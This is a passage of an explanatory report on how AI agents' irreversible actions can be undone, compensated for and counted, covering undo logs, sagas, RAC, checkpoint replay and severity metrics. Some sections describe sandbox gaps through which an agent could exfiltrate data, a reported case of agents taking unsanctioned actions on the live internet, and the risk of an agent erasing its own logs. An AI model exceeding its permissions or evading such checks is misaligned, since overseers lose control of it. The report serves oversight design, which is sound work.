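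A newsletter from the company TinyFish uses the term "commit distance" for how far an action's consequence gets from anyone who could still interrupt it. A coding agent that opens forty files and rewrites its own work has a short commit distance, because a person reviews the result before it affects any user. The distance is long for a purchasing agent that has already paid after four steps. The newsletter gives no unit for the distance, so the term is closer to a description than a measure. Still, the example complicates the proposal to count irreversible actions, because the coding agent works more independently but has the lower count.

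### Two hundred emails and one click

Suppose the shop has to tell 200 customers that their parcels will be late. The agent calls a drafting tool 200 times, and a clerk sends all the drafts with one click. Every email is irreversible under Waghmare and Sufi's rule because it delivers content to someone outside the shop, but the figures still depend on what the shop counts as an action.

| What the shop counts | Irreversible actions | All actions | Irreversible share |
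|---|---|---|---|
| Each draft and each sent email | 200 | 400 | 50% |
| Each draft and each click to release | 1 | 201 | About 0.5% |
| The agent's own tool calls | 0 | 200 | 0% |

If the agent had sent the 200 emails itself, with one call to a send tool for each, the share would have been 100%, even though the customers would have received the same emails.

Counting only the agent's own calls follows its log most closely. A count based on the labels that developers attach to tools would also come to zero, since Google's *MCP Tools Reference* marks Gmail's draft-creating tool as not destructive. Zero seems fair if the clerk reads every draft, correcting some and discarding others, but less fair if she clicks without reading, and the log records the same click in both cases. Clicking without reading is quite likely with 200 near-identical messages. Anthropic calls this "approval fatigue"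 and warns that people who repeatedly have to approve things may stop paying attention to them.

GitHub lists Copilot as the author of each change the agent saves and the developer who requested the work as co-author. When an automation starts Copilot on a schedule or after some event, GitHub attributes the work to whoever set up the automation. This prevents people from approving the work of their own automations. But a count that relied on this attribution would credit a person with changes nobody individually requested, and so might miss some of the work in which the agent has the largest part.

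The shop doesn't have to choose between the agent and the clerk if it records each email once, with separate entries for who prepared it and who released it. The 200 emails then appear as irreversible actions that the agent prepared and the clerk released. If the shop later lets the agent send such emails itself, only the second entry changes, so the record would show that the shop had removed a check, not that the agent had taken on 200 new pieces of work.

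Google's *Create and send draft emails* explains that when someone sends a draft, Gmail deletes it and creates a new message with a different ID. The sender can also replace the text while sending. To match each email to its draft and see whether the clerk changed it, the shop has to save the draft's text and record which sent message came from it.

### What waiting costs

The simplest drawback of holding an action back is delay. GitHub said it lets administrators skip approval because waiting for a person makes it slower to find out whether Copilot's code passes its tests. The shop's warning about a late parcel isn't much use if it sits in the drafts folder until the parcel arrives. If the clerk takes more than a week to review an order, the hold on the customer's card may expire and the shop will have to ask her to pay again.

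Copies also go stale. A branch of the shop's database no longer matches the live one once new orders come in. Resetting the branch brings it up to date but erases whatever the agent has done there. A draft can also become outdated, for instance if the customer writes again to say the parcel has arrived. The clerk therefore has to check the draft against the current facts, which may differ from what the agent read when writing it.

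Other tasks cannot wait, because the next step depends on a reply from outside. An agent arranging a delivery has to ask the supplier for a date before it can book a courier, so holding the question as a draft would stall the task. The shop could let the agent send the question but hold the booking. This is often a reasonable compromise, though the question still adds one to the count because it discloses information irreversibly.

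Coding agents face the same problem when they need to download software. GitHub runs Copilot behind a firewall that blocks most internet traffic but by default allows a list of sites that supply common software components. Some programs don't work in a sandbox. Docker, a widely used tool for packaging and running software, is incompatible with Claude Code's sandbox, and Anthropic suggests running it outside.

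### Where the boundary lies

A sandbox protects only while its boundary holds, and only against actions that go through it. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers the commands the agent runs and any programs those commands start, but not tools that come through MCP servers. If the shop's agent sends email through an MCP server, its messages reach customers even with the sandbox on. GitHub's firewall has the same gap, and GitHub says it "should not be considered a comprehensive security solution."

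The sandbox may also fail to start, for example because a component is missing. By default, Claude Code then shows a warning and runs the commands without it. Developers can change a setting to make Claude Code stop instead.

Approved sites are another weak point. Claude Code's proxy checks the name of the site a program requests but does not look inside encrypted traffic. Anthropic warns that approving a site as broad as GitHub can give an agent a way to send private data out. If the shop approved GitHub only so that the agent could download code, the agent could also publish the shop's customer list there.

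Whether an action in a sandbox is labelled reversible should therefore depend on what the agent could actually reach. In 2026, agents being tested at several laboratories affected real outside systems, and the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged such incidents. Days later, AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, so the agents could reach real people and organisations without escaping the sandbox. Its investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

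## Undo logs, rollback and compensating actions

When a mistake gets past the shop's sandboxes and approvals, the shop's options depend on what its systems saved. Database engineers worked out much of how to recover from mistakes decades ago, but their methods cover only changes inside a database.

### The undo log

An undo log is a record of earlier values that lets software restore them. Suppose a bank's database stores Ann's balance of €500 and Ben's balance of €200 as two rows in a table, and Ann sends Ben €100. The database has to change both rows. If the computer crashes after changing only Ann's, she has lost €100 that Ben never received.

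To prevent this, the database treats the two changes as a transaction, a group of changes that take effect together or not at all.

| Step | Undo log | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Start the transaction | Empty | €500 | €200 |
| 2. Record Ann's old balance | Ann €500 | €500 | €200 |
| 3. Write Ann's new balance | Ann €500 | €400 | €200 |
| 4. Record Ben's old balance | Ann €500, Ben €200 | €400 | €200 |
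| 5. Write Ben's new balance | Ann €500, Ben €200 | €400 | €300 |
| 6. Commit | Transaction complete | €400 | €300 |

The commit makes the transfer final. If the computer crashes before the commit, the database finds the unfinished transaction in the log when it restarts and writes the old balances back, which is called a rollback. This works only if the database saves each old balance before overwriting it.

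Logging the balance, instead of an instruction such as "add €100", makes the rollback safe to repeat. If the computer crashes again during recovery, the database can write €500 to Ann's row a second time and she still has €500.

### Where rollback stops

Until the commit, the database normally hides the half-finished balances from other users, so nobody can have relied on them. After the commit, others can rely on the new balances. If Ben spends €250 of his €300 and the bank then restores his old balance of €200, he gains €150 that he isn't owed. In *The Transaction Concept* (1981), the computer scientist Jim Gray accordingly treats a commit as final, so only a further transaction can change what the first one did. The bank can correct a mistaken transfer by moving €100 back, but this is a new payment, and it works only if Ben still has the money.

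An agent's tools may commit changes before the agent can react. Waghmare and Sufi tested a tool that lets an agent change rows in an SQLite database. The tool committed each change before replying, so when the researchers then ordered a rollback, there was no open transaction to roll back. An agent that recognises its mistake from the tool's reply would also be too late to undo it with a rollback.

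The undo log also contains only values from its own database. If the bank's software emails Ben between steps 3 and 5 and the transaction then fails, the rollback restores both balances, but Ben still has an email about money he never got. The shop's refunds have the same problem, because the payment company records them in its own database, which the shop cannot roll back.

Separate databases can commit together through two-phase commit, in which each one first confirms that it can commit and then waits for the order to do so. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025), which adapts database methods to AI agents, notes that this takes more coordination and can leave participants stuck waiting. It also requires every participant to cooperate, and an airline has little reason to hold a seat while someone else's agent compares hotels.

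### Sagas

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a looser arrangement in their 1987 paper *Sagas*. A saga divides a long job into steps T1, T2, …, Tn, each a small transaction that commits on its own. Every step Ti has a compensating action Ci, a new action that offsets it. If step Tj fails, its transaction rolls back, and the software runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order, from C(j−1) down to C1.

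Suppose an agent books a trip and finds at the third step that the hotel is full.

| Step | Result | Traveller has paid |
|---|---|---|
| T1: book the flight for €300 | Succeeds | €300 |
| T2: book a hire car for €120 | Succeeds | €420 |
| T3: book the hotel | Fails | €420 |
| C2: cancel the car for a full refund | Succeeds | €300 |
| C1: cancel the flight for a refund less a €40 fee | Succeeds | €40 |

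Undoing steps in reverse order matters when a later step depends on an earlier one. If the agent had also bought extra luggage for the flight, it would need to get a refund for the luggage before cancelling the flight.

The traveller ends up with no trip and €40 less than she started with. This is acceptable if she knew about the fee, but it doesn't restore the original state, so the flight booking was compensable but not exactly reversible. Other people could also see the steps before the saga finished. The airline may have turned a customer away because the traveller briefly held the last seat, and cancelling her booking doesn't help that customer.

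The agent could have avoided the fee by booking the hotel first. In general, a failed saga is easiest to roll back when the steps most likely to fail come early and those hardest to undo come late.

A saga's recovery can still fail. The airline's cancellation service may be down, in which case a person has to deal with the flight booking. Or the hotel's website may stop responding just after the agent submits the booking. The agent then doesn't know whether T3 succeeded, and the traveller may owe money for a room that the saga never cancels.

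### Sagas for language-model agents

In a traditional saga, a programmer knows the steps in advance and writes a compensating action for each. A language-model agent often chooses its next step only after seeing the result of the last one, so the programmer may have no list of steps to work from.

SagaLLM gets around this by having a language model draft a plan from the user's request and revise it until it meets the requirements. Once a person has approved the plan, the model turns it into a program that includes the compensating actions. The system also records which steps depend on which. In one of Chang and Geng's examples, a traffic alert arrives while the system is coordinating travel for a wedding, and this record shows which of a guest's errands need new plans.

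Chang and Geng say that a failed job ends with everything back in its original state, but their compensating actions cannot guarantee this, as the example of the traveller's €40 shows.

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, object that SagaLLM relies on a language model to write the program, choose the compensating actions and work out their inputs, any of which the model can get wrong. An unexpected failure also sends the system back to planning, which can become an expensive loop.

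RAC lets the agent choose its steps as usual while ordinary software records every tool call in a log outside the model. When a call fails, the software retries it if the problem looks temporary, then looks for another tool that could do the same job. If neither works, it uses the log to compensate for all the completed calls in reverse order, then tells the model what happened. For example, RAC would tell an agent changing a customer's flight and hotel that the flight change had been undone, so that the agent doesn't charge a fee for it.

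The software still has to identify which tool offsets which. A developer can supply the pairs, for example by labeling the flight-booking tool with the name of the cancellation tool. Without such a label, RAC uses a language model to find the match, so its criticism of SagaLLM partly applies to RAC too.

If RAC finds no compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues defend this as a practical compromise, because raising an error every time would interrupt harmless operations that have no opposite, such as printing. But many irreversible actions have no opposite either. RAC would treat the shop's email to a customer as having no side effects unless the model suggested sending a correction. A count of irreversible actions that used the same rule would miss some of them.

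The team compared RAC with SagaLLM, an ordinary agent, and an ordinary agent given instructions on how to recover. Most of the tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast and cheap model from 2025. On customer-service tasks for a telephone company, SagaLLM scored 100% and RAC 99%, but the scoring also counted giving up without leaving side effects as a success. SagaLLM completed only 2% of the tasks, while RAC completed 99%. RAC took nearly twice as long and used more tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

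The team also wrote three problems with failures that the instructions did not mention. Each system had three attempts at each.

| Problem | Ordinary agent | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines fail temporarily, and retrying works | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Machines fail permanently, and the agent has to withdraw cleanly | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| The third of three flight bookings always fails, and the agent has to cancel the other two | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

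Three attempts are too few to support much of a ranking. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, even the ordinary agent handled the permanent machine failure in all three attempts, and every system, including RAC, failed the flight problem all three times. The comparison may also be unfair to SagaLLM, because Perera and colleagues could not get its published code to run, got no reply from its authors, and repaired the code themselves.

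Even so, the tests show how compensation can distort a count. On one planning problem that both systems solved every time, SagaLLM carried out 33 compensating actions and RAC carried out none. In another test, without the usual limits, SagaLLM carried out about 34,000 unnecessary ones before giving up. Each compensating action is a tool call, so it adds to the total number of actions. If an agent makes four calls, one of them an irreversible email, its irreversible share is one in four. If it also books and cancels the same hotel 33 times, the 66 extra calls accomplish nothing, yet they lower the share to one in 70.

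### How far back to go

RAC undoes everything, which is wasteful if most of the agent's work was fine. Zhai and colleagues propose a rule for how much work to keep when a user changes her instructions partway through a job. The agent checks its past actions in order and finds the first compensable or irreversible one that conflicts with the new instructions. It goes back to the point just before that action, reversing or compensating for what it can of the work done since, and makes a new plan from there.

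In one of their examples, an agent planning an event spends eight steps on searches and drafts and then emails a proposal for an indoor dinner. The user now wants an outdoor barbecue. Under the rule, the agent keeps the first eight steps, sends a correction to the proposal and continues.

The paper proves that, given certain assumptions, this is the least wasteful point to return to. Returning to a later point would leave the conflicting action in place, and going back further would discard more work and might need more compensation.

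Exactly reversible actions can also conflict with the new instructions, although one of the assumptions is that only compensable and irreversible actions can. Suppose the shop's agent switches on a 20% discount and emails customers about it, and the owner then decides against the discount. Switching on the discount is exactly reversible, so the agent's search skips it and stops at the email. The agent sends a correction but leaves the discount on, unless it notices the problem while making its new plan.

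The rule can also undo too much, because it compensates for every compensable action after the first conflict, even those that suit the new instructions.

Zhai and colleagues tested the rule on StreamBench, a set of simulated tasks they built for the purpose. An agent plans an event, arranges travel or publishes a report in 12 to 15 steps. Right after the agent first does something it cannot exactly undo, the user sends new instructions that contradict that action. Another language model then scores the result from 1 to 5. The main results come from 144 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3 for each way of responding.

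| Response to the new instructions | Average score | Actions discarded | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent knew them from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 77,100 |
| Return to the first conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 | 136,800 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 116,600 |
| Add them and carry on | 2.78 | 0 | 137,000 |
| Ignore them | 1.99 | 0 | 110,000 |

Returning to the first conflict scored about as well as restarting and discarded far fewer actions. The number discarded was low largely because the instructions arrived immediately after the conflicting action, so the agent usually had only that one to discard. In a separate simulation without a real language model, the average rose to 2.10 discarded actions when the instructions came after all the hard-to-undo actions, compared with 7.67 for a restart.

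The rule also used about 17% more tokens than restarting. With a different model, Claude Haiku 4.5, it scored 2.07, below the 2.48 for restarting and about the same as ignoring the user.

All of StreamBench's tools are simulated, so its results provide little evidence of how recipients would react to a corrected proposal. The results do show that a record of what each action did can help an agent avoid repeating useful work.

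### Restoring an agent can repeat a payment

Many agent programs save checkpoints, copies of the agent's state that let it resume after a crash. A checkpoint doesn't include the outside world. Suppose an agent pays a supplier $500 and then crashes while asking for a receipt. If the software restores a checkpoint from before the payment, the agent has no record of paying, so it pays again.

Payment services have a standard protection against this. Each request carries a unique reference, and the service doesn't move the money again if a second request has the same reference. This works for an ordinary program, which resends exactly the same request. As Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *ACRFence*, it fails for a language-model agent because the model writes the request afresh after the restoration and makes up a new reference. The bank therefore processes a second valid payment,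 and the supplier receives $1,000. Turning off the randomness in the model's choice of words doesn't reliably fix this, because tiny rounding differences in the hardware can still change what it writes.

The team tested this with a simulated bank and Claude Code running the model Qwen3-32B. The agent paid twice in all ten trials in which the software restored a checkpoint, and never in the ten trials without a restore. The researchers designed the trials to produce the problem, so the figures don't measure how often it happens in practice. But they also found reports of related problems, including duplicate emails and repeated charges, in all 12 of the widely used agent frameworks they examined.

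They propose keeping a separate log of irreversible calls. After a restoration, another language model compares each new call with the log. If the agent is repeating a payment, the software returns the original confirmation without paying again. If the payment is different, the software blocks it until someone confirms that a new payment is intended. The team had not yet built this system. A simpler option for the shop is to have its own software create the reference from the order number, so that the model cannot change it. This would also block a legitimate second refund on the same order unless the shop made an exception.

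Later work treats restoration as a broader problem. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) sets precise rules for what should happen when an agent resumes, and tests five frameworks against them. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent and its working environment together and lets the agent keep information from earlier attempts. If that information includes the payment, the agent has a reason not to repeat it, but the bank still has to reverse any payment that was wrong in the first place.

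Restoring an agent can also make a count of its irreversible actions wrong. The bank statement shows two payments, but the shop finds only one if it counts them from the agent's conversation, because the restored conversation no longer contains the first. The shop therefore needs to keep its log where restoring the agent does not change it.

### Recovery can erase later work

Undoing an agent's mistake is simplest when nothing else has changed since. Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens when somebody keeps working after the mistake. In their first experiment, an agent edited a text file, and sometimes another edit followed. They then tried three ways of removing the agent's edit.

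One way to undo an agent's edit to a file was to restore the whole file from a copy saved before the edit. Another restored the copy only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. The last was a three-way merge, which compares the original file, the agent's version and the current version to identify the agent's changes, and removes only those.

| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
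|---|---|---|---|
| No further edits | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| Edit to a separate paragraph | Later edit lost | Left for a person | Agent's edit removed, later edit kept |
| Edit to the same line | Later edit lost | Left for a person | Left for a person |

The researchers repeated each combination with four slightly different files, making 36 observations, and got the same result every time. In 12 more observations, they deliberately made the backup unavailable, and the software withheld the agent's edit because it could not have undone the change.

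Restoring the whole file met one standard of success, an exact match with the original, even when it destroyed the later edit. Suppose the shop's agent puts the wrong refund period in the returns policy on Monday, and on Tuesday a clerk adds a new delivery address to the same file. Restoring the copy from before the agent's change corrects the refund period but also deletes the address. Returning to the old state and preserving later legitimate work are different goals, and an undo function may achieve only one of them.

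Waghmare and Sufi found the same conflict in SQLite. Removing a table that an agent had created returned the database to its original state but erased a row that someone had since added. A safeguard that checked for later changes kept the row, but only by blocking the table's removal.

A more selective undo worked better for changes to existing rows. It saved the old value and wrote it back only if the row still contained the agent's value. This reversed the agent's change even when someone had since edited a different row. If someone had edited the same row, the undo left the newer value in place.

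They also tested Git, the version-control program that GitHub is built around. Git stores a project's history as a series of saved changes called commits, which, unlike database commits, are often easy to undo. The tool's documented method of undoing a commit worked in ordinary cases. But when the agent had committed in the middle of a merge, the undo restored the files without restoring Git's record that a merge was in progress. A programmer who then committed the same files could end up with the right contents but a history that no longer showed the merge.

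If a colleague had added a commit after the agent's, the same method removed the colleague's commit from the history and left the agent's in place, because the instruction was to go back one commit. The colleague's file remained on the computer.

Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to look for weaknesses, so the results don't estimate how often recovery fails. The changes also happened one after another, whereas in a busy workplace someone might edit a file while the software is restoring it. But one clear counterexample is enough to show that a label needs a condition. Their own registry classed a Git commit as restorable, but the merge case shows that the documented undo doesn't always restore the earlier state.

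### How often recovery works in practice

Research on agents that keep information between tasks pays little attention to rollback. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works and found that only 27 (about 6%) offered any way to roll something back, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information.

The figure of 27 combines restoring the agent's own memory, compensating for a half-finished job and undoing effects on the outside world. Ding and colleagues think it is almost certainly too high for outside effects alone. But the collection focuses on memory and stored state, so it contains many works on retrieval, and the 6% does not describe research on agents in general.

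Commercial and open-source agents offer recovery features, but public reports of their use rarely describe a full recovery. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, examined 38 coding agents and other agent systems and found 128 reports of a recovery feature in real use. Of these, 19 described a full recovery, 54 a partial one, and 45 a failure, while 10 were unclear. Rollback fully recovered the work in one of 15 reports, and resuming from a checkpoint did so in one of 27.

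Some of the failures resemble those in Waghmare and Sufi's experiments. A user of the coding agent Aider undid a bad edit and also lost their own unsaved changes to the project. In another product, Kilo Code, the undo function reversed the main agent's edits but not those of its subagents.

These figures are not failure rates, because most of the reports come from GitHub issues, where users describe problems and rarely mention that an undo worked. AI agents also did the initial classification, although Hapuarachchi checked every final label himself.

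None of the 38 systems could compensate for an agent's effects on outside services, as SagaLLM and RAC are designed to do. Two could clean up some of their own changes after a failure, but neither could, for example, cancel a flight the agent had booked. Hapuarachchi co-wrote RAC, so he has an interest in finding this gap, but anyone can check the finding against the public sources he used.

Plain logs had the best results. They led to a full recovery in seven of 25 reports, and none of the 25 described an outright failure. People used the logs to find out what the agent had done and then repaired the damage by hand, because a log cannot restore anything by itself.

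## Turning irreversible actions into a number

The logs people use to repair an agent's mistakes are also the natural source for a count of its irreversible actions. But the same log can yield several figures, and one can fall while another stays the same or rises.

### Five measures

In the table, a run is one job, from the request to the agent's final answer.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Count per day | irreversible calls ÷ days |
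| Share of tools | tools that act irreversibly ÷ tools available |
| Share of calls | irreversible calls ÷ all calls |
| Share of runs | runs with at least one irreversible call ÷ all runs |
| Severity-weighted count | Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight of irreversible call i |

Suppose the online shop's agent does 100 jobs and sends 100 emails a day. The shop keeps backups and can recover refunds, so email is the only one of the agent's four tools that is irreversible. On Monday, every job handles a double charge and takes the usual four calls. On Tuesday, the shop tells the agent to check more records first, which adds 16 lookups to each job. On Wednesday, the agent prepares 99 internal reports using four lookups each, then in the last job uses four lookups and 100 emails to tell customers about a delay.

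| Day | Irreversible calls | All calls | Share of tools | Share of calls | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 100 | 400 | 25% | 25% | 100% |
| Tuesday | 100 | 2,000 | 25% | 5% | 100% |
| Wednesday | 100 | 500 | 25% | 20% | 1% |

The daily count and the share of tools don't change. The share of calls drops from 10% to 1% on Tuesday, because customers get the same ten emails but the agent makes 1,000 calls instead of 100. If better agents read more before they act, the irreversible share of their calls could fall while they took on more of the shop's work.

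The share of runs with at least one irreversible call depends heavily on how long the runs are. If a fraction p of calls is irreversible and the calls are independent, a run of n calls contains at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At Anthropic's figure of 0.8%, this gives about 8% for a ten-call run and 55% for a 100-call run.

Real calls are not independent, since an agent that emails one customer about a delay will probably email the next one too. Suppose 100 runs of 100 calls contain 80 irreversible calls in total. The share of runs with at least one irreversible call is 80% if each falls in a different run, but only 8% if eight runs contain ten each. The average is 0.8 per run in both cases, because expected values add up even when the actions depend on each other. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same property to add up the expected harm from an agent's actions.

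The share of calls and the share of runs can differ widely. Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 1,209 recorded runs in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet did ordinary simulated tasks. Their rules required approval for about 22% of the 8,761 calls, but about 85% of the 770 successful runs contained at least one such call. These figures also include compensable and hard-to-recover actions, so the shares for irreversible actions alone would be lower.

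### The reversibility ratio

The share of tools is the only one of the five that the shop can calculate before the agent has done anything. The reversibility ratio of Zhai and colleagues uses the same list of tools. For a task T, it is

ρ(T) = (tools that change nothing or have an exact undo) ÷ (all tools available for T).

The remainder, 1 − ρ, includes compensable tools as well as irreversible ones. The shop's lookup changes nothing, and its backups make the deletion exactly reversible. The email and the refund cannot be exactly undone, so ρ is 2/4.

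Zhai and colleagues then state as a corollary that, in a run of n actions, the expected number with an unavoidable cost is at least (1 − ρ)n. For the shop's agent, a 20-call run would contain at least ten such actions on average. The corollary needs an assumption about how often the agent uses each tool, but it doesn't include one.

Let q be the expected share of calls that go to tools without an exact undo. The expected number of these calls is qn, which is at least (1 − ρ)n only if q is at least 1 − ρ. This condition holds if the agent spreads its calls evenly over its tools or favours those without an exact undo. It fails for Tuesday's jobs. Each has 20 calls, of which 17 are lookups and one is a deletion that the shop can reverse, so only two calls go to tools without an exact undo, whereas (1 − ρ)n is ten.

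The same paper's benchmark seems to supply another counterexample. Its event-planning task has 15 planned steps, and the first eight are searches and drafts that cost little or nothing to undo. In one version ρ is 0.25, so the corollary requires an average of at least 11.25 costly steps, but an agent that follows the plan can take at most seven. The number can be lower still, because a costly step has an unavoidable cost only if it conflicts with what the user later asks for.

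The irreversible share of tools could be very different from the irreversible share of calls. Waghmare and Sufi put 115 of the 536 tools in their registry, or 21.5%, in the irreversible class R4, while Anthropic's figure is 0.8% of actions. The two figures cover different tools and use different definitions, so their ratio means little, but agents that mostly read data would be expected to produce a gap in this direction.

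### What the log has to record

The other four measures need a record of what the agent did, and a list of tool names isn't enough. *Auditable Agents* (2026) proposes separate metrics for whether a log mentions an action at all (Action Coverage Rate) and whether the entry has enough detail to reconstruct it (Record Fidelity). For example, if a log shows that an agent called a database but leaves out the query, the shop can include that call in its total but can't tell whether it searched a table or erased one. Even a logged query can be misleading, because a database command starting with SELECT, which normally only reads data, can trigger a function that changes it, as Waghmare and Sufi point out.

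An entry for the deletion in the double-charge case might look like this:

| Field | Example | Why the count needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Run and time | Job 311, Monday 10:42 | To calculate the share of runs, and to check what the agent read earlier |
| Tool and arguments | Delete record; order 4417; one row | To tell a small deletion from a huge one |
| Target | Duplicate entry in the orders table | To know what someone would have to restore |
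| Environment | Live database | To exclude deletions in a test copy |
| Approval | Released by a clerk at 10:41 | To separate the agent's decisions from the clerk's |
| Recovery route | Monday's backup, which the shop can restore itself | To choose the class |
| Undo window | 30 days | To know when the class will change |
| Outcome | Succeeded | To exclude calls that did nothing |

Whether an action can be undone can depend on the exact software in use. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into a web form, closed the tab without saving, and reopened it with the browser's restore function. Chromium and Firefox restored text typed in a plain text box, but Safari 18.5 did not. None of the three restored text typed in an editor that allows formatting. A reader therefore can't tell from a log entry of only "close tab" whether the text was recoverable.

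The software has to record the recovery route when the agent acts. Ding and colleagues explain that without this record, an auditor can see the data's current state but not how an earlier action changed it. For a similar reason, Waghmare and Sufi require that when a call is classed as restorable because a saved copy exists, the audit record must point to that copy.

Guidance on logging agents already covers much of the list. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to record inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs, outcomes and the agent's reasoning. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) sketches a log entry that links each call to its session, the agent's plan, the permission it used and the version of the policy that authorised it. The entry also records how often the agent has changed the plan since the user approved it. To count irreversible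 actions, the shop must also record the recovery route and the undo window.

The agent must not be able to edit these entries, or a compromised agent could erase the evidence. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes storage that only accepts additions, and chains of entries in which changing an old entry leaves a detectable mismatch. It also warns that a complete log can contain personal data, which makes it attractive to thieves. The shop can limit this risk if it only wants a count, because the recipient's address is enough to label an email under Waghmare and Sufi's rule. To judge how serious the email was, the shop would also have to keep the text.

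### One row and a million rows

An agent that deletes a million rows with one call adds one to the count, the same as an agent that deletes a single row. Deleting the million rows one call at a time would add a million. The unweighted count therefore depends partly on the design of the deletion tool. Severity weights are meant to correct for this.

The simplest approach is to give each type of tool a fixed weight. *Recursive Governance* (2026) assigns 0.5 to tools that read internal data, 1 to those that read external data, 2.5 to those that make reversible changes and 5 to those that take irreversible actions such as wire transfers. These weights don't reflect scale, so a deletion without a backup counts as 5 whether it removes one row or a million. Adding them up also makes ten internal read-only tools count as much as one that sends wire transfers. The paper therefore uses a bounded formula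 instead of a plain sum, so that an agent with dozens of harmless tools doesn't end up in the highest risk tier.

Zhang and colleagues take the size of an action into account:

c = clip(c_base × M, 0, 1)

Here c_base is a fixed severity for the tool, and M is a factor for magnitude, such as the number of records or the amount of money. The clip function keeps the result between 0 and 1. Someone still has to choose how to calculate M, and the result depends heavily on that choice. For example, if c_base is 0.1 for a deletion and M is the number of rows, ten rows already reach the maximum, so a million rows weigh no more than ten. If M is instead 1 + log₁₀(rows), one row weighs 0.1 and a million rows weigh 0.7. Neither version reflects what the rows contain, though a million expired login records may matter less than the only copy of one customer's contract.

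Zhang and colleagues designed c to help decide which actions to check, so they multiply it by the estimated probability that the action is wrong. In their simulation, a system that ranked actions by this product had serious errors in 5.82% of runs, compared with 14.75% for one that ranked them by probability alone. Both systems used the same amount of computing, but the first asked for human approval nearly twice as often. The simulation also gave most irreversible actions a consequence of at least 0.55 and counted an error as serious if its consequence was 0.45 or more, so a system that considered consequences was likely to do well.

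To measure integration, the shop should leave the probability out. Otherwise the figure would fall whenever the agent became more reliable, even if the agent sent just as many emails.

Another option is to grade each run by its worst action. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) does this for runs in which someone tries to hijack an agent. Its scale runs from L0 for no harm to L6 for a chain of increasingly serious actions. An irreversible action that affects only the user is L3, one that reaches somebody else is L4, and one that gives somebody new access is L5. Many trivial actions can't raise the grade, but repeating a serious action usually can't either, so a run that leaks one customer's address gets the same L4 as a run that leaks a thousand. The scale also grades ordinary emails L0 because they don't help the attacker, so the shop would have to drop that rule before using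 the scale in a count.

### POLAR's graded score

All these weights measure how much an action matters. *POLAR*, a paper from October 2026, instead scores how fully someone could reverse the action, from φ = 0 (irreversible) to φ = 1 (exactly reversible).

A person first lists ways to undo each tool's effects and gives each entry a weight w, up to 1, for how confident they are in it. Before the agent's tool call runs, the software searches the list for a sequence of steps that would reverse the call and scores each step.

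| What the list contains | Score φ |
|---|---|
| Another tool exactly undoes the action | w |
| The action is reversible while some condition holds | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool compensates, with some loss | w × (1 − loss) |
| The action uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| The action has an outside effect, such as an email | 0 |

The score of the whole sequence π is that of its weakest step u:

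φ(π) = min φ(u)

Suppose a recovery takes two steps, an exact undo with w = 1 and a compensation with w = 0.9 and a loss of 0.1. The steps score 1 and 0.81, so the sequence scores 0.81. The software blocks any call that scores below 0.80, so this call just passes.

The score combines confidence with loss, so it doesn't distinguish a known loss from a risk that the undo will fail. A score of 0.81 can describe a compensation that loses a tenth of the value, as in this example, or an exact undo that the person is only 81% confident about.

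The researchers tested the software on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, using six mostly small models. The average task score, on a scale from 0 to 1, improved in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. On the airline tasks, four models' scores rose by between 0.11 and 0.18. On the shop tasks, one model's score fell by 0.24, perhaps because the software blocked returns and exchanges that customers may legitimately have wanted.

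Even the airline gains may have little to do with the graded score. In a separate test with the model Qwen3-8B, the full system gained 0.080, while a version that accepted only exact undos gained 0.087. The airline's list contained no exact undos, so that version refused almost every change. The task score also doesn't measure how much harm the refusals prevented.

The shop could still adapt φ for counting by adding up 1 − φ over all calls. In the double-charge case, the lookup adds 0 and the email adds 1. If the refund scores 0.81 and the deletion scores 0.99, they add 0.19 and 0.01. The total is 1.20 out of four calls, or 30%, compared with 25% for yes-or-no labels. This method counts actions near the boundary as partly irreversible, but it also makes 100 recoverable refunds count as much as 19 emails, which few shopkeepers would accept. The scale may also be coarser than it looks, since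 φ took only four values among the 979 recovery sequences that the software approved: 1, 0.99, 0.855 and 0.81.

### When the labels are wrong

If irreversible calls are rare, a labeller that is nearly always right can still get their share badly wrong. Suppose 800 of an agent's 100,000 calls, or 0.8%, are irreversible. A labeller with a sensitivity of 90% flags 90% of these, or 720. If its specificity is 99%, it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,200 calls, or 992. It therefore flags 1,712 calls in total, which puts the irreversible share at 1.7%, more than twice the true figure.

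| | Irreversible | Not irreversible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 720 | 992 | 1,712 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 98,208 | 98,288 |
| Total | 800 | 99,200 | 100,000 |

The labeller flags 1.7% of calls as irreversible, more than twice the true share, and only 42% of the flagged calls are actually irreversible. False alarms outnumber correct flags because there are far more reversible calls than irreversible ones, so the labeller has more chances to flag a call wrongly.

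If the shop knows both error rates, it can correct the share. Let p be the true share, q the observed share, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The flagged calls consist of correct flags and false alarms, so

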